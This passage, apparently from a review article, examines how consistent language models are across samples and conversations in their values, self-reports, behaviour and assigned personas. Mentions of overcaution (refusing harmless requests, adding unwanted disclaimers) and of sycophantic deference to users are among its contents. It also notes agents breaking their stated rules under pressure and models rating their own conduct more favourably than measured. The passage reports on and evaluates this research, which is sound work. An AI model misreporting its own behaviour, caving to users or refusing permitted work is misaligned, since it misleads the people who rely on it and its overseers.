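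The size of this effect is uncertain. The runs differed in question order as well as in their random draws, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. In the 2025 preprint of the study, Tosato and colleagues found no significant overall increase on the original questionnaires. In the published version, they added the GPT-OSS and Claude models and found an increase in every family they tested.

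### How one value relates to another

Questionnaires on values allow a stricter test of coherence than checking whether similar questions get similar answers. In the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, values form a circle. Neighbouring values, such as independence and seeking new experiences, are compatible, while opposite ones, such as independence and conformity, conflict. People who rate one value highly tend to rate its neighbours highly too, and its opposites lower.

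Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, asked whether a model resembles one person within a conversation and a population across conversations. They tested GPT-4, Gemini Pro and four open models as follows:

1. They put all 57 questions of a values questionnaire in one prompt. Each question described a person, and the model rated its similarity to that person from 1 to 6. Three questions covered each of 19 values.
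2. They collected 300 responses for each type of prompt at temperature 0, and another 300 at temperature 0.7.
3. They calculated the correlation between every pair of values across the 300 responses.
4. They drew a map in which strongly correlated values lay close together.
5. They aligned this map with one based on 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups, and added up the squared distances between matching points. A perfect match would score 0.

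With a plain prompt, the scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.92, so the relations between values were not very human-like. The best scores, from 0.10 to 0.23, came from *value anchoring*, in which the prompt tells the model to answer as a person with a particular priority, such as "obeying all rules and laws". Giving the model a name, demographic details or a short invented biography worked less reliably.

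The plain-prompt result doesn't necessarily mean that the individual responses were incoherent. Correlations require variation, and a model that gave the same coherent answers every time would show no variation. Rozen and colleagues report that plain prompts tended to produce either almost no variation between responses or different answers to questions about the same value. The mismatch score doesn't distinguish these cases, although they have opposite implications for stability. At temperature zero, some of Gemma 2 27B's value scores did not vary at all, so the researchers couldn't calculate a mismatch score for it.

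Value anchoring supplies the missing variation through the prompt, so its success is weak evidence about whether a model has stable values of its own. But the ratings within a response were coherent. The prompt mentioned only one priority, yet models also rated the neighbouring values high and the opposite ones low. For all but one model, the average ratings closely followed a sine wave around the circle of values. Changing the sampling temperature made little difference. GPT-4 scored 0.23 at temperature 0 and 0.22 at 0.7, and Gemini Pro scored 0.11 at both.

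The source of this coherence is less clear. Rozen and colleagues suggest that models may learn the relations between values from ordinary text or during later training. Schwartz's theory is also widely published, so models might reproduce the circle partly because they have learned descriptions of it.

The study also compared the average importance of each value. Many combinations of model and prompt ranked the values much as people do, with correlations above 0.8. These correlations are weaker evidence of coherence than the map, because averages don't show which answers occurred in the same response. A set of responses could have human-like averages even if every response combined values that rarely go together in one person.

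*Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026), a follow-up, supports the main result with seven other models and a shorter questionnaire on ten values. It repeated each prompt 100 times at temperature 0.7. The fit between the models' value maps and the human one was around 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

The researchers also tried several ways of combining the responses into a simulated population. Giving each of the ten value prompts equal weight produced an average score of 0.794. The best method, which scored 0.828, added responses without a value prompt to represent the 53 percent of people who have no single dominant value. In both mixtures, the differences between respondents came largely from the prompts. Sampling the model repeatedly without a value prompt would not have produced the same range of values.

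### Values in short and long answers

Most questionnaires ask for a number or a choice, but people often want advice or an argument from a model. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) compared the values that models expressed in short and long answers. It tested five families of small models (7 to 9 billion parameters) before and after post-training.

The short answers were choices in 1,360 everyday dilemmas. In one, Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status. The dataset links disclosure with values such as honesty and courage, and silence with values such as privacy and independence. Because each choice involves several values, the researchers used TrueSkill, a system for rating players in team games. They treated the values linked to the chosen action as the winning team, and TrueSkill estimated the strength of each value from many such contests.

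For the long answers, the researchers asked the model for 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those based on the values it most preferred. GPT-4o then identified the values in each argument. Each value's preference score is the negative of its average position, so that values mentioned earlier score higher. For example, if privacy first appears in the second of ten arguments in one response and the fourth of ten in another, its average position is 0.3 and its score is −0.3.

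Preferences in short answers correlated only weakly with those in long answers, and post-training strengthened the correlation modestly. Answers with 10 and 20 arguments agreed more with each other than either did with answers with 5 arguments, especially on the everyday dilemmas.

Nair and Wang measured stability separately by drawing ten long responses at temperature 0.9, each with ten arguments, and correlating the value rankings from every pair. Post-training made the rankings more stable. They were also more stable for everyday dilemmas than for questions on subjects such as crime and technology. OLMo 7B had notably low agreement between samples.

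That instability may explain some of the disagreement between short and long answers. In psychology, a standard formula relates the correlation between two imperfect measures to their reliabilities:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

If short answers had a reliability of 0.6 and long ones 0.5, the observed correlation between them would be at most about 0.55, even if both reflected the same values. Nair and Wang suggest that instability may explain the weak correlation between OLMo's short and long answers.

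The two methods also measure preferences differently. A choice between two actions shows which set of values the model favored, while the order of arguments shows which values it mentioned first. A person might mention kindness first in a long discussion and still decide that honesty matters more. The weak correlation is good evidence that short tests can't stand in for long answers, but weaker evidence that the models' values changed.

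Rankings can also stay stable while individual answers change, because each ranking combines answers to many dilemmas. For example, a model could support confronting a friend in one sample and oppose it in the next with little change in its overall preferences.

Studies that change the question test robustness to rewording, in a broad sense, rather than consistency on the same question. According to Nair and Wang, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-Laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) compared answers across paraphrases, translations, and multiple-choice and open-ended formats.

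### Changeable and resistant to correction

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, argue that models' values are both changeable ("swing") and resistant to correction ("rigidity"). The evidence for the two claims comes from different experiments, and some of it has little to do with values.

The study tested repeated samples with emoji prediction, in which a model guesses the emoji that belongs with a tweet. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 answered each question five times at temperature 0.2. On more than half of the questions, the five answers were not all the same, while answers to mathematics problems were highly consistent. Yet each model usually favoured one emoji for a given question, and that emoji was often wrong. The average share of the most common answer exceeded accuracy by 0.39 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for DeepSeek-V3.

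These results are compatible, because a model that chooses the same emoji four times out of five is inconsistent by one measure and 80 percent consistent by the other. But several emojis can suit the same tweet, and a preference for one of them isn't really a value. The experiment therefore shows some instability on a subjective task, but it doesn't measure how often a model would change its answer about a value such as the importance of tradition.

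Zhang and colleagues gave 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. They asked each question in 625 contexts that varied economic conditions, social norms, risks to the community and social hierarchy, which came to about 150,000 queries per model. Many of the contexts change the situation as well as the wording, so a different answer isn't necessarily inconsistent. For example, someone can reasonably care more about security when their community is in danger.

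Despite these changes, the answers stayed within a narrow range. Eleven of the 21 models in the main comparison varied less than the least varied national group of people. Zhang and colleagues argue that researchers should treat a model as a diverse population because its values form a distribution, but their results seem more like those of one respondent in many situations. The human variation came from different people, while much of the models' variation came from contexts that the researchers wrote.

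Reasoning made the models 10 to 14 percent less sensitive to economic conditions, social norms and hierarchy, but 13 percent more sensitive to risk. This is compatible with the finding in PERSIST that reasoning makes ratings less stable, because a model can respond less to its circumstances and still reach different conclusions when it reasons about the same question twice.

To study how much values resist change, the researchers tried to shift ten values in each of two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. They looked for the least intensive method that moved a value by more than a threshold based on typical differences between countries, starting with prompts, then step-by-step reasoning, then fine-tuning. If none of these worked, they classified the value as requiring further pretraining.

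Prompts alone shifted the value far enough in most of the 20 combinations of model and value in the original test, and in 17 of 20 on a second dataset. The researchers class Qwen's rating of power as needing fine-tuning, but they also report that a targeted prompt raised it from 0.44 to 0.85. The clearest exception was tradition, which neither prompts nor reasoning moved far enough in either model on either dataset. In Qwen, fine-tuning failed too.

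## What a model says about itself and what it then does

A steady questionnaire score is useful mainly if it predicts behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving 12 models both questionnaires on the Big Five traits and self-regulation and tasks adapted from psychology experiments, such as a card game about risk. In people, some of these traits are associated with some of these behaviours. For example, agreeable people conform more to others' opinions.

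The models showed little of the relationship between self-reported traits and behavior that is found in people. Only about 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those ran in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its self-reported agreeableness but had almost no effect on how often it gave in to a user. The largest Qwen model was an exception, with 82 percent of its links in the same direction as in people.

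In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), largely the same group questioned whether this test was fair. They point out that even in people, broad traits predict specific behaviours poorly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. The earlier study had also put the questionnaires and the tasks in separate conversations, so a model's questionnaire answers were not in its context when it performed the tasks.

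### Asking about the behaviour itself

The new study used a questionnaire based on psychologist Icek Ajzen's 1991 Theory of Planned Behavior. In this theory, the best predictor of an action is the intention to perform it. According to *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025), an intention depends on a person's attitude to the behaviour, the social pressure they perceive (the *subjective norm*), and how easy they think the behaviour would be (*perceived behavioural control*). In people, intentions and behaviour correlate at about 0.47.

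A Big Five question asks whether the model is generally cautious. The new questions asked the model to rate, from 1 to 7, how much it agreed that it intended to follow a loss-averse strategy in a particular card game. Each task had two versions of the questionnaire, which named different policies.

| Task | What the model does | Policies in the two questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Chooses how many of 32 cards to turn over in each of 20 rounds, knowing that a loss card cancels the round's gains | Loss-averse; gain-seeking |
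| Sycophancy | Judges 52 moral dilemmas, and judges each again after the user suggests the opposite answer | Independent judgement; deferring when uncertain |
| Honesty | Answers 30 factual questions, rates its confidence, then rates it again after seeing its answer | Calibrated confidence; stable confidence |
| Implicit bias | Sorts words such as "peace" and "violence" between two social groups | Unbiased sorting; fast, intuitive sorting |

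"Honesty" here concerns how a model reports its confidence, not whether it lies.

The researchers tested 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B. They gave each model the questionnaire and the task either in the same conversation, without telling the model to act on its answers, or in separate conversations. They ran each model with every combination of three temperatures, three random seeds and three system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation). With two questionnaires for each of these 27 combinations, they had about 54 pairs of scores per model and task.

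The behaviour score, from 0 to 1, measured how well the model's behaviour matched the policy in the questionnaire. For example, turning over very few cards would score high for the loss-averse policy and low for the gain-seeking one. The researchers correlated the ratings with these scores within each model, then averaged the correlations across models.

### The same link in one conversation and in two

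The table gives the correlation between self-report and behaviour in each condition. The self-report is the attitude rating for honesty and the intention rating for the other tasks. The last two columns give the correlations between the two conditions for self-reports and for behaviour.

| Task | Link in one conversation | Link across separate conversations | Self-report consistency | Behaviour consistency |
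|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 | +0.59 | −0.02 |
| Honesty | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.81 | +0.45 |
| Risk-taking | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.23 | +0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.52 | +0.98 |

The link for sycophancy vanished when the researchers separated the questionnaire from the task, while most of the link for honesty remained. The drop for risk-taking was not statistically significant. The link for implicit bias was inverted in both conditions. The Big Five questionnaire predicted almost nothing even within one conversation, where its best correlations on the first three tasks were 0.06 to 0.07.

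The link between what a model said about itself and what it then did varied widely by model. When the researchers pooled the tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a positive link across separate conversations, at 0.65 and 0.66. Qwen3 235B's link fell from 0.72 within a single conversation to −0.14 across separate ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's link was −0.53 even within a single conversation.

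### A stable disposition or an effect of the context

A model's questionnaire answers may agree with its behaviour in the same conversation for two reasons. Training may have given the model a stable disposition that affects both. Or the questionnaire may influence the behaviour because it is still in the context when the model acts, an effect that psychologists call *priming*. Testing the behaviour in a new conversation should remove the priming but not the disposition.

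Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the sycophancy link came from priming. The models described themselves fairly similarly in both conditions (+0.59), but their behaviour in one did not predict their behaviour in the other (−0.02). On average, models deferred to the user on 55 percent of dilemmas with no questionnaire in the conversation, 43 percent after the questionnaire about deferring, and 0 percent after the one about independent judgement. A safety test that asked about independence first would have made these models look far less sycophantic than they were.

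Even a questionnaire unrelated to the task changed behaviour. After the Big Five questions, models deferred on only 17 percent of dilemmas and turned over 13.2 cards per round, compared with 8.9 cards without a questionnaire.

To test whether the models had simply lacked a stable identity to carry between conversations, the researchers also assigned each model 30 personas, such as a former Olympic discus thrower. The personas made the self-reports steadier, raising the correlation between intention ratings in the two conditions from 0.53 to 0.67. But the link between self-report and behaviour across separate conversations rose only slightly for sycophancy, from −0.07 to +0.09, and fell for honesty, from +0.53 to +0.38. None of the nine models that had lacked a positive pooled link gained one.

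A correlation between a model's self-ratings and its behaviour does not prove a disposition, even when the two are collected in separate conversations. The matched conversations had the same system prompt and temperature, and either could affect both the ratings and the behaviour. Matching the seeds creates almost no connection between the conversations, because the same random draws select different tokens when the text is different.

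Measuring behaviour in a separate conversation from the questionnaire also removes both the model's answers and the questions that named a policy. If a model defers less after a questionnaire about independent judgement, it may be following its own stated intention or just picking up the idea of independence from the questions. The researchers could check this with data they already have, by pairing the ratings from one conversation with the behaviour from another that began with the same questionnaire. If the link were equally strong in these mixed pairs, the model's own answers would not explain it.

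### What the correlations measure

One of the study's checks suggests that the sycophancy result came mostly from the questions. For each combination of settings, the researchers compared the two runs that differed only in the policy named, and tested whether a larger difference in stated intention went with a larger difference in behaviour. The correlation was +0.46 for risk-taking but −0.02 for sycophancy. The +0.47 for sycophancy in the main results therefore reflects an overall difference between the two questionnaires, and models whose ratings differed more between the policies did not show a larger difference in behaviour.

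The study's scatter plots show the same thing, with the points for sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias forming two separate clouds, one for each policy. Only risk-taking has a gradual trend within each cloud. The best evidence that a model's ratings track its actions therefore comes from the task with the weakest positive link between the two in the main results.

The scoring also helps explain the inverted link for implicit bias. A model whose word-sorting was equally biased in every run, at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, would score 0.2 against the unbiased policy and 0.8 against the fast, intuitive one. If it rated its intention to follow the unbiased policy at 6 and the fast one at 4, the higher rating would always go with the lower score. The correlation would be −1 even though nothing the model said had any effect on what it did.

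A negative correlation therefore shows that models endorse unbiased sorting and then sort in a stereotyped way. This mismatch is serious, but it doesn't show that a stronger intention to be fair leads to more bias. Kocielnik and colleagues compare the result to people, whose implicit bias sometimes persists or grows when they try to suppress it. The correlation in their check on matched pairs was +0.16, which gives little support for this comparison.

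The behaviour consistency figures need similar care, because they compare runs that had a questionnaire in the context with runs that did not. Several models had strongly negative figures for sycophancy, including −0.96 for Qwen3 235B. Random variation would produce values near zero, so these values probably come from the scoring. For example, a model that defers on 90 percent of dilemmas without a questionnaire scores 0.1 against independence and 0.9 against deference. If it defers on 0 percent after one questionnaire and 43 percent after the other, it scores 1.0 against independence and 0.43 against deference. The order of the two scores reverses, so the runs with and without a questionnaire correlate negatively, even if the model would repeat its behaviour exactly in every new conversation of either type.

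The −0.02 is good evidence that sycophancy depends on context, but it is little evidence about stability across samples, because the prompts differed.

The honesty result rests mainly on three models. Across separate conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B had correlations between 0.86 and 0.97, while seven others were at 0.15 or below. The researchers averaged correlations with Fisher's method, which first converts each correlation r to

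z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

and converts the average back at the end. This gives very strong correlations extra weight. The ordinary average of 0.97 and 0.15 is 0.56, but Fisher's method gives 0.81. A regression that weights the models more evenly puts the honesty link across separate conversations at 0.34 instead of 0.53.

Kocielnik and colleagues also report that the average correlation within one conversation, leaving out implicit bias, was 0.40, which reached the human level. But the human correlation shows whether people who intend more strongly to do something are more likely to do it, while the model correlation compares one model with itself under different settings and policies.

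For the same reason, the study is a harsh test of the Big Five. Broad traits are meant to distinguish one respondent from another, and a single model's trait scores hardly varied, with standard deviations of only 0.13 to 0.21 on a five-point scale. The researchers used two opposing policies to create variation for the questions about intentions, but not for the Big Five questions. They say this was deliberate, because they wanted to test the benefit of asking about a specific behaviour. Comparisons between models were inconclusive because there were only eleven. Models with higher neuroticism scores took fewer risks, as the researchers expected, but models with higher openness scores showed more implicit bias, contrary to their expectations.

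### Changing one earlier word

There is more direct evidence that a model's own words influence what it writes next. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, asked 22 open models pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess mainly a hobby?" He inserted the first answer himself, as if the model had given it, and made two versions of each conversation that differed only in whether that answer was Yes or No. If p is the probability that the model says yes to the second question, the effect of the first answer is

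ln(p / (1 − p)) after Yes − ln(p / (1 − p)) after No

An effect of 1 would mean, for example, that the probability of a yes rises from 0.50 to 0.73. The questions are identical in both versions, so any difference must come from the one inserted word.

The first answer shifted the second in all 22 models, although the prompt contained no instruction to be consistent. Armstrong also found a single pattern of internal activity that carried most of the effect. Removing it left at most 17 percent of the effect in any model, while removing a random pattern left most of the effect intact. The influence can also work against agreement. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, strengthening the pattern for "yes" made "yes" less likely as the second answer for 96 percent of questions.

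Because Armstrong chose the first answers, the experiment shows that agreement within a conversation can arise without a prior disposition. It doesn't show that stated intentions guide behaviour, since it tested opinions and not actions. Seeing an earlier answer also makes models less likely to abandon it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), models that received advice on a question changed their answer 17.2 percent of the time when their first answer was visible and 33.2 percent when it was hidden.

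### Tests on newer models

The 11 models in the main study are from 2024 and 2025, and no known study has repeated its comparison of shared and separate conversations on newer ones. But *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether self-reports predict behaviour in models including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The researchers used nine evaluations, including tests of sycophancy, lying under pressure and misuse of tools, each with many conditions. In the sycophancy test, each condition was an academic subject, and the researchers measured how often a model gave up a correct answer in that subject when a user objected. They then asked the model to estimate its own rate for each condition and correlated the estimates with the measured rates.

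The average correlation was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the model could see the exact test questions, but asking how "capable AI agents in general" would behave worked about as well, at 0.28. The average of other models' estimates about themselves reached 0.35. The larger, newer models were not detectably better at describing themselves than the small ones.

The estimates were stable when the researchers asked again, so the problem was not noise. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models have learned a general picture of how AI assistants behave and describe that picture when asked about themselves. A model's self-report could then predict its behaviour simply because the model behaves like a typical assistant, which is another possible explanation for links that remain when the two are measured separately.

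Models also tended to rate themselves favourably. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they put their own rates 15 percentage points below those of AI agents in general. But this bias isn't universal. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) found an average gap of 22.7 percentage points between questionnaire scores and behaviour in written scenarios. The gap was widest for rash behaviour under negative emotion, where models often described themselves as more impulsive than they were.

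Psychologists designed these questionnaires for people, but a questionnaire designed for language models also found a gap between self-report and behavior. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. The answers formed five reliable traits, but they correlated with human ratings of the models' actual responses at only 0.09 on average. Wordiness was a partial exception, at 0.40.

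Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (October 2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, looked inside four small open models for the cause of the gap between self-report and behaviour. They changed the models' internal activity directly and kept the questionnaires and gambling tasks in separate conversations, so that neither could prime the other. Patterns of activity derived from descriptions of risk-takers changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but never changed behaviour. Patterns derived from the models' own choices changed behaviour in all 16 tests but had little effect on the questionnaire answers.

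By combining the two kinds of pattern, the researchers could make a model describe itself as more cautious while it took more risks. This worked in 69 to 89 percent of attempts, although it should be difficult if one disposition controlled both self-description and behaviour. The behavioural patterns also did not reflect a general taste for risk, because only 7 percent of their effect carried over from one gambling task to the other.

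Self-reports are even less informative when they never vary. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), AI agents expressed a strong commitment to their rules in every run, but broke them under pressure in 2.9 to 6.2 percent of runs, depending on the model. Because the agents' commitments were all much the same, an operator could not have used them to predict which runs would include a violation.

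## Assigned personas within and between conversations

Kocielnik and colleagues found that assigning a persona can make a model's self-reports more consistent without linking them to its behaviour. This is a problem for anyone who uses models as simulated patients, students or survey respondents, because the persona has to shape what the model writes, last through the conversation and reappear in the next one.

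*Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) used one questionnaire on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) to measure stability both within and between conversations. The questionnaire has 12 questions, a maximum score of 36, and separate self-report and observer forms. Seven models played an adult with high, moderate or low symptoms, or received no persona. Each persona had three prompt versions meant to be equivalent.

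In the first experiment, which covered 3,473 independent conversations, the models described a typical working day and rated their own symptoms. Three models then rated each description without knowing the persona. In the second, which covered 1,370 conversations, models talked to a neutral partner for 18 turns, and the researchers collected both kinds of rating at turns 6, 12 and 18. As a check on the model raters, five psychologists scored 20 of the descriptions, and their average scores agreed closely with those of the model raters.

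### What the 92 percent share hides

In the first experiment, the persona accounted for 92.3 percent of the variance in self-reports, the choice of model for 0.3 percent and the prompt version for 0.5 percent. The researchers attribute the remaining 6.8 percent to differences between repeated runs under identical conditions and conclude that the personas are very stable.

The 92 percent partly reflects which personas they chose. The share is

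persona share = variance between personas / (variance between personas + variance within personas)

The average self-report was 1.2 for the low persona, 18.5 for the moderate one, 29.0 for the high one and 14.7 with no persona. The low and high personas are near opposite ends of the scale, which makes the variance between personas very large, however much the models vary from run to run. The share of total variance that lies between conditions therefore depends on which conditions are included, even though the models' answers stay the same. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, it is about 93 percent for all four conditions, 71 percent for the moderate and high personas alone, and 14 percent for the moderate persona and no persona.

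A small share of a large variance can also amount to a noticeable number of points. The standard deviation of all the self-reports was about 11 points, so 7 percent of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 points.

Part of that 7 percent comes from prompt wording rather than repeated runs. The statistical analysis assumes that changing the prompt version shifts every persona's score by the same amount, but the shifts differed. The version that described symptoms on a seven-point scale gave the moderate persona an average of 15.1, compared with 21.1 for the version in ordinary prose. For the high persona, the seven-point version gave the higher score, 30.1 against 28.2. These opposite effects partly cancel, so the prompt's share is low and the rest of its effect is counted in the remainder. A six-point gap between supposedly equivalent prompts shows poor robustness to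 rewording, which the 0.5 percent figure does not reflect.

The condition with no persona gives a clearer view of across-sample stability, because each model had only one prompt and about 50 runs.

| Model, with no persona | Average self-report | Standard deviation across runs | Average rating of its description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9 | 0.88 | 2.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 17.5 | 0.92 | 0.3 |
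| GPT 5.1 | 16.1 | 1.24 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.5 | 1.36 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.0 | 2.83 | 5.1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 12.4 | 3.53 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.9 | 6.28 | 1.9 |

The pooled standard deviation for this condition, 4.45, describes none of these models well. Claude gave nearly the same score every time, while DeepSeek's scores ranged from 0 (no symptoms) to 17 (almost the level of the moderate persona). Differences between models account for slightly more than half of the variance in this condition, but only 0.3 percent in the main analysis.

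Claude's steady score does not describe its writing well. It reported more symptoms with no persona (17.9) than when playing an adult with moderate ADHD (15.7), yet the raters found almost no symptoms in its account of a working day.

### Why the character seems to fade

Self-reports hardly changed over 18 turns. The high persona averaged 28.2 at turn 6 and 28.4 at turn 18. But the raters' average for that persona fell from 17.5 to 14.0, and their average for the moderate persona fell by 2.4 points. The drop for the high persona ranged from 1.3 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 5.5 for GPT 5.1. Ratings of the high persona also varied more between conversations, with the standard deviation rising from 2.5 to 3.9.

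The models may not have lost the character. The questionnaire directly covers the traits in the persona description, while a neutral partner's open questions may lead to subjects where inattention doesn't come up. The measurement could also be flawed, because the raters read all the text accumulated so far and may have judged longer texts differently. They also agreed with each other less at turn 18 than at turn 6.

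A follow-up from May 2026 makes the first explanation more likely. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had five models play school students in conversations of nine turns. This time, the raters scored each block of three turns separately, so each score covered about the same amount of text. The models filled in the questionnaire in a separate branch of the conversation, so they couldn't copy earlier answers. The partner asked open questions in some conversations and, in others, fixed questions about lessons, group work and homework, in random order.

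The high persona's rating fell by 4.0 points with open questions but by only 0.1 with the fixed questions, so the models could evidently still play the character in the last three turns when a question prompted them to. The persona description in the prompt works much like the private note in Hangman, since the model has access to it at every turn and in every new sample.

The fading still matters to a teacher practising with a simulated student, because the teacher sees only the conversation. Fixed questions reduce the problem, but the researchers caution that these questions can make a conversation less natural and may repeatedly bring out the behaviour the raters are looking for.

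The researchers also argue that steady self-reports reflect more than surface instruction-following, since the models gave suitable scores even though some questions share no words with the prompt, such as one about avoiding new challenges because one doubts one's abilities. But the total score doesn't show how a model answered individual questions, and a model that recognised an ADHD questionnaire could also give high ratings throughout without a detailed representation of the character.

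The moderate persona is a weak test for another reason. Models told only that they were students rated their own symptoms at 18.2 on average, almost the same as the 18.0 for the moderate persona. Raters could easily tell the two apart from their descriptions of a school day, which they scored at 4.4 on average for the models told only that they were students and 16.6 for the moderate persona.

### Questioning a persona about its life

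Kim, Im and colleagues (2026), in *PICON*, used a method borrowed from police interrogation to test whether a character has a consistent life story, which a symptom questionnaire doesn't test. An automated interviewer asked ten questions about matters such as age, work and children, then 40 follow-up questions based on the answers. It also searched the web to check claims about real places and organisations. Finally, it repeated the first ten questions.

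The researchers interviewed 63 people and 80 personas, ten from each of eight groups. Three of the groups were Character.ai, a commercial service, and OpenCharacter and Consistent LLM, which are models fine-tuned for role play. The other five groups used persona descriptions with Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers later asked the personas the ten opening questions again in new conversations, with no record of the earlier ones.

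The table gives the share of answers that didn't contradict earlier ones, the share that addressed the question, and the share of the ten opening questions that got a matching answer the second time.

| Group | No contradiction | Real answers | Match in same conversation | Match in new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.94 | Not tested |
| DeepPersona | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
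| Human Simulacra | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Nemotron | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Descriptive Persona | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Twin 2K 500 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| OpenCharacter | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Character.ai | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Consistent LLM | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.31 |

Groups that contradicted themselves less were only slightly more stable across conversations, with a correlation of about 0.35 between the two scores. The correlation rises to 0.82 when one group, Consistent LLM, is left out, and eight groups are too few to establish how strongly the scores are related. But a low rate of contradiction doesn't guarantee stability. Five groups scored at least 0.96 for avoiding contradictions, and their stability in new conversations ranged from 0.31 to 0.92.

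Consistent LLM avoided contradictions partly by addressing only 20 percent of the questions. Because an agent can avoid contradicting itself by not answering, Kim and colleagues combine the two scores in a way that penalises a low value on either. Consistent LLM's combined score is 0.31, compared with 0.90 for people.

Factual accuracy has the same weakness. The web search refuted none of Consistent LLM's claims, but the agent made few checkable ones. Character.ai made many more, and about a fifth of those it confirmed were false.

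Some contradictions appear only when a reader combines several answers. One persona named a spouse, later said this person had died in 2004, and then gave 2018 as the date on the marriage certificate. A test that compares answers two at a time can miss such contradictions.

Consistency when a question is repeated in the same conversation predicts stability in new conversations better than the contradiction score does, with a correlation of about 0.89. Most of that correlation comes from the gap between the three weakest groups and the rest. Among the five groups that used Gemini 3 Flash, those whose answers matched better in the same conversation tended to have slightly worse matches in new ones.

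The three weakest groups were also more consistent across conversations than within one. When questions were repeated, OpenCharacter's answers matched 59 percent of the time in a new conversation but only 14 percent in the same one, where its first answer was still in the context. The repeated questions came at the start of the new conversation but after 40 others in the same one. A long interview could therefore move these agents away from their opening answers in a similar way each time, like the imaginary model that always writes A and then B. The changes could be large, as when one persona's birth year moved from 1999 to 1944.

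The researchers also tried greedy decoding with the questions in a shuffled order. The five Gemini groups became slightly more stable, but OpenCharacter's score fell from 0.59 to 0.40 and Consistent LLM's from 0.31 to 0.15. Greedy decoding should reduce variation, so the shuffled order probably caused these drops, though the experiment changed both at once. These scores can't be compared with a human figure because the researchers didn't interview people a second time in a new conversation.

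### Survey answers and writing style

Large surveys of simulated people can measure run-to-run variation more precisely. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built personas from real participants in the European Social Survey. Each persona had 31 attributes, including country, age, health and 21 personal values. In the repeat test, GPT-5-mini answered 15 survey questions three times as each of 1,000 personas, with every answer in a separate call.

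Answers from the same persona were identical in 70.5 percent of pairs, and all three answers were identical in 57.9 percent of cases. The average intraclass correlation (ICC), with personas as the groups, was 0.825, so about four fifths of the variance came from steady differences between personas and the rest from differences between repeated runs.

These two measures can rank the same questions in opposite orders. Political interest had the highest rate of identical pairs of any question, 92.1 percent, but the lowest ICC, 0.645. In the main study, GPT-5-mini had answered "Quite interested" for 88.6 percent of personas, so two different personas would match at least 78 percent of the time. Because the personas' answers differed so little, the few that changed between repeats made up a large part of the variance. On personal responsibility for climate change, only 62.2 percent of pairs matched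 exactly, but the ICC was 0.947 because personas differed widely on that 11-point scale and repeated answers tended to be close together.

Writing style seems much less stable. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight models write three self-introductions for each of 1,144 personas at temperature 0.9. They measured seven features, including length, variety of vocabulary, hedging and emotional words. The average ICC ranged from 0.166 for MiniMax-M2-Her, a model designed for role play, to 0.505 for Qwen3-4B. For MiniMax, more than 80 percent of the variation in these features was between introductions by the same persona.

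Part of the gap probably arises because the survey prompts gave personas values closely related to the questions. For example, the importance a persona placed on caring for nature accounted for 62 percent of what the persona could predict about GPT-5-mini's answers on climate responsibility. When Suchecki and Florès removed the three most influential attributes for each question, the personas explained about half as much of the variation in answers. Persona descriptions don't include comparable details about style, such as how often to write "maybe" or how long sentences should be.

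In a self-introduction, the model also chooses which facts to mention. Xiao and colleagues used keyword searches and found the persona's gender in 89 percent of introductions but its social class in only 23 percent. A survey question fixes the subject and allows only a few answers, which can hide small changes. For example, a persona's leaning that varies between 6.6 and 7.4 from run to run rounds to 7 every time.

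Counting words in short texts also lowers the ICC, even if a persona's habits never change. Suppose that introductions contain two hedging words on average, and that the personas' own long-run averages have a variance of 1. If hedging words occur at random at each persona's fixed rate, the counts for a given persona will vary with an average variance of 2. Then

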